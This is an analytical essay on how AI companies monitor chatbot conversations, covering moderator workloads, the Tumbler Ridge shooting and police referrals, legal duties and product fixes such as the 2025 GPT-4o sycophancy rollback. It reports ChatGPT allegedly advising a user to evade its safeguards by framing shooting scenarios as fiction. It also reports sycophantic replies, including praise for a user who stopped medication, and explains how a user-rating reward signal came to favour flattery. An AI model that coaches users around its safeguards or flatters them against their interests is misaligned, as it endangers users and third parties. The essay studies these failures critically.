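AI providers tend to describe the size of their review teams without giving numbers. OpenAI calls the team that reviews threats to others "small", and Anthropic has said that a small number of authorized staff can see the enforcement results from Clio. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many cases each reviewer handles. European law may not change this soon. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026) notes that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August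 2026. The wording of the act applies the staffing requirement only to very large platforms, although DFRLab describes it as covering search engines too.

The Pulitzer Center's investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* suggests that OpenAI has had too few reviewers. It describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. One worker, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. A reviewer who reaches a conversation late can still ban an account or help improve a classifier, but the person in the conversation may already have come to harm.

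Chats also take longer to review than posts. At 250 words a minute, reading Allan Brooks's million-word conversation would take about 67 hours. Reviewers therefore need summaries or excerpts, and the person or software that produces them influences the decision.

### Speed, quotas and psychological injury

In 2019, The Verge described conditions at a contractor's office in Phoenix that reviewed posts for Facebook. One moderator handled up to 400 posts a day, spending an average of less than 30 seconds on each. The accuracy target was 95%, measured by whether a second reviewer agreed. A moderator who understood a post better than the second reviewer could therefore lose points for a correct decision. The office allowed nine minutes of "wellness time" a day to recover from upsetting material.

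Moderators elsewhere have alleged similar or higher speeds in lawsuits. A former YouTube moderator alleged in 2020 that reviewers had to watch 100 to 300 videos a day with an error rate of no more than 2% to 5%. YouTube settled in 2022 for $4.3 million without admitting liability. In 2021, a contractor's employee who moderated TikTok videos alleged that she worked 12-hour shifts, had at most 25 seconds per video and watched several at once. TikTok declined to comment on the lawsuit but said it was expanding its wellness services for moderators.

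Text can be harmful to read too. In 2021 and 2022, workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. They told Time magazine that they read 150 to 250 passages a day. Sama disputed this and said it expected about 70 a shift. *The dark happenings behind the scenes of ChatGPT* (Bakar, 2025) describes nine-hour shifts, which would leave two to four minutes per passage by the workers' figures and nearly eight by Sama's. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* reports that counseling was available but was not enough to deal with the workers' distress.

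The largest known settlement came from a lawsuit that Selena Scola, a former Facebook moderator, brought in 2018. She alleged that the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder and that Facebook had failed to protect moderators. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 current and former moderators in the United States, without admitting wrongdoing. The average was about $4,600 each before legal fees. Each person was to get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also agreed to mute videos by default, show them in black and white, and give moderators access to licensed counselors.

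That settlement did not cover moderators in other countries. In December 2024, The Guardian reported that a doctor in Nairobi had diagnosed PTSD in all 144 former Facebook moderators he assessed for a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. Because of the lawsuit, Meta did not comment on the diagnoses, but it said that it required contractors to provide counseling and that moderators could blur images or remove the color. The people assessed were suing over their injuries, so the result can't show how common PTSD is among moderators generally.

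Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 moderators who were not part of any lawsuit, and more than a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often tended to report more distress. People in distress may have been more or less willing to answer the survey, but the link with exposure supports the moderators' claim that the material itself contributes to the harm.

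Showing images in black and white and offering counseling may reduce the harm to reviewers, but neither gives them more time for each item. High quotas also make decisions worse, because a reviewer with 30 seconds and limited knowledge of the language can struggle to tell a joke, a quotation and a threat apart.

### Replacing reviewers with models

Sparing people this work is a good reason to use models. Models can also review far more material than people can, and cover languages for which a platform has no moderators. OpenAI uses AI judges to look for harmful or mistaken replies across millions of conversations in multiple languages. The judges quote the evidence and describe the likely effect on the user, and they have found some problems that users did not seem to notice. But when a user hasn't noticed a problem, there is no complaint to check the judge's finding against.

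Meta reported in March 2026 that, in early tests, its newer AI systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. This is strong evidence that the systems do better in that category, which involves repeated phrases and links. We can't infer from it how they would do with harassment, which depends more on context.

OpenAI made a more direct comparison in 2023. GPT-4 labeled content about as well as lightly trained moderators, but experienced, well-trained moderators did better than both. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap may have closed. The result still depends on which people a model replaces, since a tired contractor with a quota of 400 posts is easier to outperform than a specialist who has an hour.

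Human reviewers make many mistakes. Barrett cites Mark Zuckerberg's estimate that Facebook's reviewers got more than one in ten decisions wrong. At about 3 million reviewed items a day, that would be at least 300,000 mistakes daily.

The largest trial of moderation with few reviewers was unplanned and began in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices. YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review, accepting that this would lead to more mistakes.

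| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6.1 million | about 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos restored after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

YouTube brought more reviewers back that September. Facebook, by contrast, took action on less suicide and self-harm content when it had fewer reviewers, because it relied on people to judge that material. Both companies used programs much weaker than today's language models, so the error rates are out of date. But the episode shows that losing reviewers can produce too many removals in one area and too few in another.

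Automation may also make decisions less sensitive to local differences. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms, found that the platforms made the vast majority automatically and applied them uniformly across Europe, and that automated decisions were faster. The database lacked information about language, so the researchers couldn't check whether automation worked worse in some languages than in others.

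Appeals catch some mistakes. European users can take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they resolved in one period, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, found more than 1,700 decisions wrong and described striking, recurring problems (Glismann, 2026, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*). The 52% is not a platform's general error rate, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. It also combines mistakes by people and programs, so it doesn't show which make more.

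The best argument for keeping some human reviewers is that a company needs them to check how well its models work, since a second model could make the same mistakes as the first. Meta and Pinterest both use people for these checks. Offenders also adapt, and may hide instructions in a post to trick the model that reads it. A company can reasonably leave most repetitive, graphic material to models, but should keep well-trained people for appeals, unfamiliar abuses and random samples of the models' decisions.

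### The privacy of private chats

People may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Sam Altman has said that conversations with AI should have the same sort of privacy as conversations with a therapist. But Dazed points out that ChatGPT has no end-to-end encryption, so OpenAI can read its users' chats.

After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI announced that it might report some conversations to the police. Techdirt described this as a plan to spy on users and argued that understandable demands for accountability push companies toward surveillance. Part of the objection is that people with violent thoughts they don't intend to act on might stop talking about them if a stranger could read the conversation, and might lose a chance to be steered toward help.

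A human reader can protect users from a program's mistakes. For example, a reviewer can recognize that a flagged murder scene is fiction before the company bans the novelist who wrote it. If nobody may read flagged chats, a company has to either let the program decide alone or do nothing about possible violence. The comparison with therapy also supports some exceptions to confidentiality, since therapists in many US states may or must break it when a patient seriously threatens someone.

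But a patient knows who the therapist is, and a licensing board can punish a therapist who misuses what they hear. A ChatGPT user has no such relationship with a reviewer. Reviewers would also read the chats of about 10,000 harmless people a week in the earlier invented example, even with the second filter.

Human review is easiest to defend when the possible harm is severe, software has already narrowed down the cases, and users know that it happens. To protect privacy, a company can hide users' names until a reviewer confirms a problem and record who opens each conversation. Showing reviewers fewer messages also protects privacy, but it can remove the context they need to tell whether a user is planning harm or writing fiction.

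### Project Lily

In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for another kind of review, in which they read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticize the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. The company calls this Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents and real prompts. Contractors may see whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

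Project Lily is a borderline case of post-launch monitoring. It mainly aims to improve the product, and a contractor who rates a cooking answer is not looking for harm. However, the documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Both changes could reduce the kind of harm Brooks experienced. The project is best understood as product improvement that sometimes corrects a harm the company already knows about. To count as monitoring, it would also need a way for contractors to report new dangers they notice, such as a person who seems to be losing touch with reality.

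The privacy objection is stronger here than for flagged chats. A possible threat to someone's life gives a company a specific reason to read a conversation. Better replies are a general benefit, which the company could also pursue with volunteers or paid testers. People who know they are in a test may not talk to a chatbot as they would alone at night, but the company could still ask users for clear permission before reading their conversations. OpenAI lets users opt out of having their conversations used to improve its models, which protects only those who know to look for the setting. One person who works with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations.

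## When a flagged conversation should be reported to police or family

A reviewer who finds a worrying conversation has many options short of calling the police. They differ in who learns about the conversation and what can go wrong.

| Response | Who learns of the concern | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers | Nobody | The user can rephrase the request or try another chatbot |
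| Crisis message | The user | The user can ignore it |
| Ended chat or paused account | The user | It may only delay someone who is determined |
| Ban | The user | The company loses sight of the person |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | Someone the user knows | It needs a linked account or a named contact |
| Referral to the police | The authorities | Officers may search, frighten or arrest a harmless person |

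In October 2026, OpenAI announced that if a user's recent chats contained warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more careful with information that someone could misuse. ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat when a user seemed fixated on seriously hurting someone, and several ended chats could lead to a temporary account pause, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

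A ban works well against a fraudster who needs the chatbot to write letters, but much less well against someone who already has a gun. OpenAI says it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If that succeeds, the person can't use ChatGPT to prepare an attack, but the company also gets no further warning of one.

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alert contains only what the parents need to keep the teenager safe. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. In October it was still working on a similar notice for paused accounts.

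In April 2026, OpenAI announced a trusted contact feature for adults. A user names someone in advance, and OpenAI can notify that person if the user may need support. This answers much of the privacy objection, because the user has agreed to it. But someone planning to hurt others has little reason to name a contact. Parental alerts don't cover a teenager who uses an account that no parent has linked. An alert can also do harm if the parent is the cause of the teenager's distress.

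### Self-harm and threats to others

When a user talks about suicide, ChatGPT is supposed to acknowledge their feelings and direct them to help. According to Gizmodo, when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, the conversation goes to human reviewers, who can report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

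There are other reasons to treat the two differently. The intended victim of an attack doesn't know about the conversation and can't take precautions, whereas a crisis message can reach a suicidal person directly. A police visit to someone in crisis can end in forced hospitalization or violence, and fear of one may stop people from telling anybody how they feel. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week showed possible signs of suicidal planning or intent, so reporting even 1% of them would mean 12,000 referrals a week.

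OpenAI makes an exception for minors. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. The distinction between danger to oneself and danger to others is also hard to maintain when one person poses both. Some attackers kill themselves afterward, so a reviewer who treats suicidal messages only as a reason to offer help could miss part of the evidence of a threat to others.

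### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse detection systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal later reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence and that OpenAI's staff had debated whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to them.

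OpenAI considered a referral but saw neither an "imminent and credible risk" to other people nor any planning of serious violence, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. The company defended having a high threshold for referrals, arguing that too much enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for example if officers arrive at the door unannounced.

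Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect until after the attack. On February 10, 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

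The government of British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Nobody can know whether this is true. The police would have had eight months to act, and they already knew the household. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to the lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have given them reason to look again at who had access to guns, but their earlier visits had not prevented the attack.

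ChatGPT's own behavior is also in dispute. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. It also called an ammunition device she 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested improvements, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

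OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the user's requests and urged her over 500 times to seek professional help (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). This supports the argument that ChatGPT often tried to discourage her. It doesn't help OpenAI's case on reporting, because the refused requests could also be many warning signs. How much OpenAI should have inferred from them depends on what she asked for and how many of the refusals came before the ban.

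### Who decided, and what the courts have to settle

According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the lawsuits allege that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning," that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders vetoed the recommendation. They also allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and that OpenAI put its reputation ahead of safety.

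OpenAI denies the claims, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that investigators report to him. Kwon also rejected the claim that the people who make such decisions don't prioritize safety. His denial of Lehane's involvement does not establish who made the decision.

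The phrase "attack planning" is also inconclusive, because it may be the name of a category the software looks for, and a reviewer who reads the conversation could conclude that it contains no plan. But if the central allegation is true, the people assigned to assess the danger had already recommended a referral, so better criteria alone would not have solved the problem. OpenAI would also have needed a rule about who could overrule that recommendation and on what grounds.

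In April 2026, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement." British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Victims and relatives filed seven lawsuits in California that month, and teachers, students and other witnesses filed 30 more in September. Eby blamed the new cases on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued on September 21. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

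OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. It had filed dozens of motions by mid-September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed, allowing only narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. In a motion reported on December 7, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. The court has not yet ruled on that argument.

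OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had discussed the user months before the attack.

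### The new criteria and the 200 referrals

About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI said that under its newly changed rules, it would have reported Van Rootselaar's messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026)). It also set up a direct channel with Canadian police.

In a post that April, OpenAI said it still notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, but that reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing. Investigators assess the overall danger using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

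The wording "imminent and credible" therefore hasn't changed since the shooting, but the evidence needed to meet it has. Suppose a user describes a school shooting in detail and mentions having a gun, but names no school or date. A strict reader of the old wording might have dismissed the case. Under the April criteria, one reviewer could refer it and another could reasonably disagree. The post doesn't include the structured criteria, so outsiders can't tell which reviewer would be following the rules.

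OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement for the third quarter of 2026. That is about two a day, or fewer than one for every 4 million people who use ChatGPT in a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose which countries and agencies received the reports, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters.

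Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far it has lowered its threshold for reporting. The number also doesn't show whether the referrals were right. To judge that, OpenAI would need to learn what the police found and check whether people it decided not to report later hurt anyone. That check matters because Van Rootselaar would have been counted among the people it didn't report. OpenAI has promised a regular safety report from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these figures.

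Referrals are easy to confuse with emergency data requests and reports of child sexual abuse. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, but in those cases the authorities approached the company. In the same six months, it sent reports about child sexual abuse to NCMEC at about 300 times the rate of referrals, partly because US law requires companies to report child abuse material once they know about it.

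### The rules at other companies

In their published policies, other companies mostly reserve the right to contact the authorities without explaining when they will do so. Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to disclose personal data if it decides this is necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Google's policy on government requests covers cases where it reasonably believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm, with examples including school shootings and suicide prevention. Meta's rules on violence provide for working with law enforcement when there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety.

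All three are written more broadly than OpenAI's criteria, since none requires the danger to be imminent, and Google's also covers suicide. But they allow the company to report a user without requiring it to. OpenAI's April post gives users a better idea of what will happen to a flagged conversation, because it describes the steps between a flag and a report to police.

### What the law requires

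US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. Since 2024, this duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it deliberately fails to report.

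The law does not require companies to search for the material. If it did, judges might treat a company's search as a government search, which usually needs a warrant, and could exclude the evidence from a trial.

The Stored Communications Act permits services to report threats of violence but doesn't require them to. A service covered by the act may give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service, but it doesn't require operators to call the police.

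European law goes further. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. They must promptly tell the authorities if they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are under way or are likely to happen. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, since a suspicion is enough and the crime doesn't have to be imminent.

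It is less clear how Article 18, which covers hosting services, applies to a chatbot. A saved chat history looks like stored user information, but a reply the model has just written does not. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, but that doesn't settle the question, because the act defines search engines separately from hosting services. Article 18 also applies only to what a company knows, and the act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users.

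Canada has required internet services to report child sexual abuse material since 2011. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, federal officials summoned OpenAI's safety team and threatened regulation if the company didn't change. OpenAI responded with its new criteria and police contact channel. British Columbia is also asking the California court to order OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Such an order would bind only OpenAI.

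### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists can have a duty to protect people their patients threaten.

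The duty arises when a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning them or calling the police. California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

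OpenAI told the court that it doesn't have the duty of a therapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person." But the comparison seems reasonable, because the company, like a therapist, may be the only other party that knows about a threat. The *Tarasoff* court decided that protecting life could outweigh a patient's confidentiality, even though confidentiality is essential to therapy. A chatbot company doesn't seem to have a stronger claim than a therapist to stay silent.

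OpenAI's position also differs greatly from a therapist's. A therapist has met the patient, knows their history and can ask another question if a remark is ambiguous. OpenAI may have only an email address and a text that could be part of a novel. The rule also covers what a therapist should have noticed, and that part would be especially difficult to apply. If OpenAI were liable for every threat its software missed, it would have a strong reason to read far more private conversations.

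That objection is weaker once trained staff have read a particular conversation and discussed calling the police. By then the company has made an individual assessment, much as a therapist does. A court could impose a duty at this point without requiring companies to search everyone's chats. Companies might respond by reviewing fewer conversations so that they learn of fewer threats.

OpenAI might still win on the question of an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a juvenile offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood, and killed one within a day of his release. The California Supreme Court ruled that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. When a user threatens an unnamed school, it is similarly hard to warn the victims, but easier to call the police, who can look for the target themselves.

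### The argument for a lower bar

The argument for reporting more people depends on four premises:

1. People who describe violence in a worrying way are much more likely than others to commit it.
2. The company sometimes knows something that the police don't.
3. The police can use the information to prevent an attack.
4. A missed attack is so much worse than a needless report that many needless reports are acceptable.

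In a 2002 study of 37 school attacks, the US Secret Service and the Department of Education found that in 81% of cases at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. This doesn't mean that most people who talk about an attack will carry one out, and no company has published figures on how often flagged users later become violent.

Tumbler Ridge supports the second premise, since OpenAI had seen the conversations and the RCMP hadn't. The third premise is plausible but far from certain. In the *Tarasoff* case, the police detained the suspect after a warning but then released him.

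The fourth premise can be written as a rule. Let p be the chance that the person would attack, s the chance that a report would stop the attack, L the harm of an attack, and C the harm of reporting a harmless person. Reporting does more good than harm if

p × s × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless report, and a report stops one attack in five. (Both numbers are invented.) The company should then report anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.5%. At that threshold, it would accept about 1,000 needless reports for each attack it stopped.

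So the company shouldn't wait until an attack is probable. The rule also doesn't require the attack to be imminent. A plan for next year can be worth reporting if the danger is great enough, and the extra time may help the police.

But a company following this rule would report a very large number of people. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot with 1 billion users, two filters left 18,100 people for review each week, of whom 45% were planning violence. Even if only one in 50 of those planners would ever attack, the average person in the group would have about a 0.9% chance of attacking. That is above the 0.5% threshold, so the company would report all 18,100 each week. OpenAI reports about 15 people a week. The rule also leaves out how so many reports would affect the police and other users, and it depends heavily on how much harm a needless report does.

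### The man held for 54 days

OpenAI's October post linked to two news stories as evidence that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, whom authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers.

OpenAI gave information about the man to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police arrested him. He spent 54 days in detention and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts the start of his detention around June 20, so the referral was probably not among the 200 that OpenAI reported for July through September.

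His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could change how an investigator understands the man's messages. They might show that he and the chatbot were writing a story, or that ChatGPT kept returning to the subject. They might also show that he rejected repeated offers of help, which would strengthen the case against him. OpenAI complains in the Tumbler Ridge litigation that its opponents quote conversations selectively, so it has good reason to send the police complete ones.

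Neither the man's arrest nor his release shows whether the accusation is true. If it is, the referral may have saved a child's life, but if it is false, an innocent man lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son because of something he typed to a chatbot. Brazilian authorities decided to hold him, but could do so only because OpenAI had reported him.

### The argument for a higher bar

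One premise of the case for caution is that most people who meet a low bar for reporting are harmless, which is almost certainly true because real attackers are so rare. Another is that a report can seriously hurt a harmless person, and the Brazilian case makes it hard to dismiss such reports as brief misunderstandings. The harm also depends on the country, but OpenAI's published criteria don't distinguish between a visit from a local officer who knows the family and arrest by a police force that mistreats prisoners.

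Another premise is that people will stop confiding in a chatbot, or switch to another one, if they expect it to report them. OpenAI's account of Van Rootselaar offers a little evidence for this. After ChatGPT's answers became more cautious, she reportedly wrote that she disliked the newer updates and would use a different AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. She was reacting to the answers rather than to a fear of the police, but when a person leaves for either reason, the company can no longer see their warning signs. Companies have begun to address this problem for child abuse. OpenAI now exchanges signals with other companies through Lantern, according to Newsroom America, but that program doesn't cover planned shootings.

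The last premise is that too many reports would make each one less useful. Stanford researchers led by Shelby Grossman found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which of the many NCMEC reports would lead them to a child in danger, partly because companies often left out important details.

These are strong objections to reporting people automatically or in large numbers, but they are weaker when a trained reviewer has read the whole conversation and believes the police should know. OpenAI makes about two referrals a day worldwide, which is unlikely to overwhelm anyone. It would therefore be reasonable to report a serious and credible threat even without signs that an attack is imminent. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, and a strict test of imminence would exclude many cases like it.

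A lower bar for reporting would make it more important to report carefully. A company can send the police the full conversation, including the chatbot's replies, tell them what its reviewers were unsure about, and ask what the investigation found. It can also keep a record of the cases it narrowly decides not to report, and review them again if the person returns under a new account.

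## How companies correct a product after harm is found

Banning or reporting a user deals with only one person. If the product itself causes the harm, the company has to change it for everyone, and the quickest changes are seldom the most thorough.

| Correction | What it can fix | Time it takes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions to the model | Tone, or the handling of a known kind of request | Hours | Unrelated answers, since the instructions apply to every conversation |
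| New filter | Requests or outputs that a program can recognize | Hours for a word list, weeks for a trained classifier | Harmless requests that look similar |
| Limit on a feature | The amount of harm, or some users' access | Hours to days | Ordinary use beyond the limit |
| Rollback | A fault that came with the latest release | About a day | Improvements in the same release |
| Withdrawal | Any harm that depends on the feature | Hours to switch it off, often months to bring it back | Every harmless use |
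| Retraining | Behavior the model learned in training | Weeks to months | Other things the model did well |

The times are rough, and they assume that the company has already decided to act.

Engineers can quickly change a model's instructions by editing the text of its system prompt, without changing the model itself. But the model keeps the behaviors it learned in training, and the new instructions may suppress them in some conversations and not in others. A filter, which blocks a request or a reply, also leaves the model unchanged. It works until people find wording it doesn't detect.

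In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot made threats and declared its love for a journalist during long conversations. Ten days after launch, the company limited each conversation to five questions. The limit prevented harmless long conversations as well as troubling ones, and Microsoft began raising it within days.

Withdrawing a feature is the surest way to stop the harm it causes, but companies tend to resist this because they lose the whole feature. In February 2024, Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced images such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Google took about six months to bring the feature back, at first only for paying customers.

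These corrections work best in combination. A company can change the model's instructions within hours, roll back to an earlier version the next day, and retrain the model over the following months, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025.

### How much harm happens before the correction

A simple formula shows why the delay matters:

harm = harmful events per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to repair) + harm that continues afterward

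In a hypothetical case, people use an image generator to make 10,000 abusive images a day. The company notices after 5 days, takes 3 more to decide what to do, and finishes the repair 2 days later. By then, people have made 100,000 abusive images, and copies remain online.

Even an instant repair would prevent only 20,000 of the images, because the company spent eight of the ten days noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A crude restriction on the feature, imposed on the day the company noticed the problem, would help more. If it cut the number of new images by 80%, the remaining five days would add 10,000 images instead of 50,000, for a total of 60,000.

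The last term can also grow larger than the first. A repair that stops 95% of the images still lets through 500 a day, which adds up to another 100,000 over 200 days.

The formula assumes the daily number is constant, which it rarely is. If a harmful use is spreading, the company should add up each day's actual number instead, and the later days will make up most of the total. The formula also counts an image that three people saw the same as one that three million saw.

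### Why OpenAI released a sycophantic model

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

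With two signals, the total score might look like this:

total reward = w₁ × primary score + w₂ × user rating

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights the company chooses. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering answer gets 0.4 and 0.9. (OpenAI hasn't published its weights or scores, so these are invented.) On the primary signal alone, the honest answer wins. With equal weights of one half, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more common, although nobody asked for it.

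OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back each day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

HH did worse in the "vibe check." The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was left out of the formal test results, which would itself be a fault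 in the review process.

OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among its pre-launch checks, though its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease. It went ahead because of the metrics, and a week later said this was "the wrong call."

### The rollback and what it restored

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

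OpenAI believes that the new system prompt it introduced on Sunday night as a quick fix removed much of the harm. The full rollback took until Tuesday because engineers had to keep the service stable while they replaced the model. About five days passed from when the first users received the faulty model to the end of the rollback. This was fast, partly because the fault was so obvious. A subtler fault would have produced fewer complaints.

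But the version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG, from late March, was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion took place in May, after the rollback.

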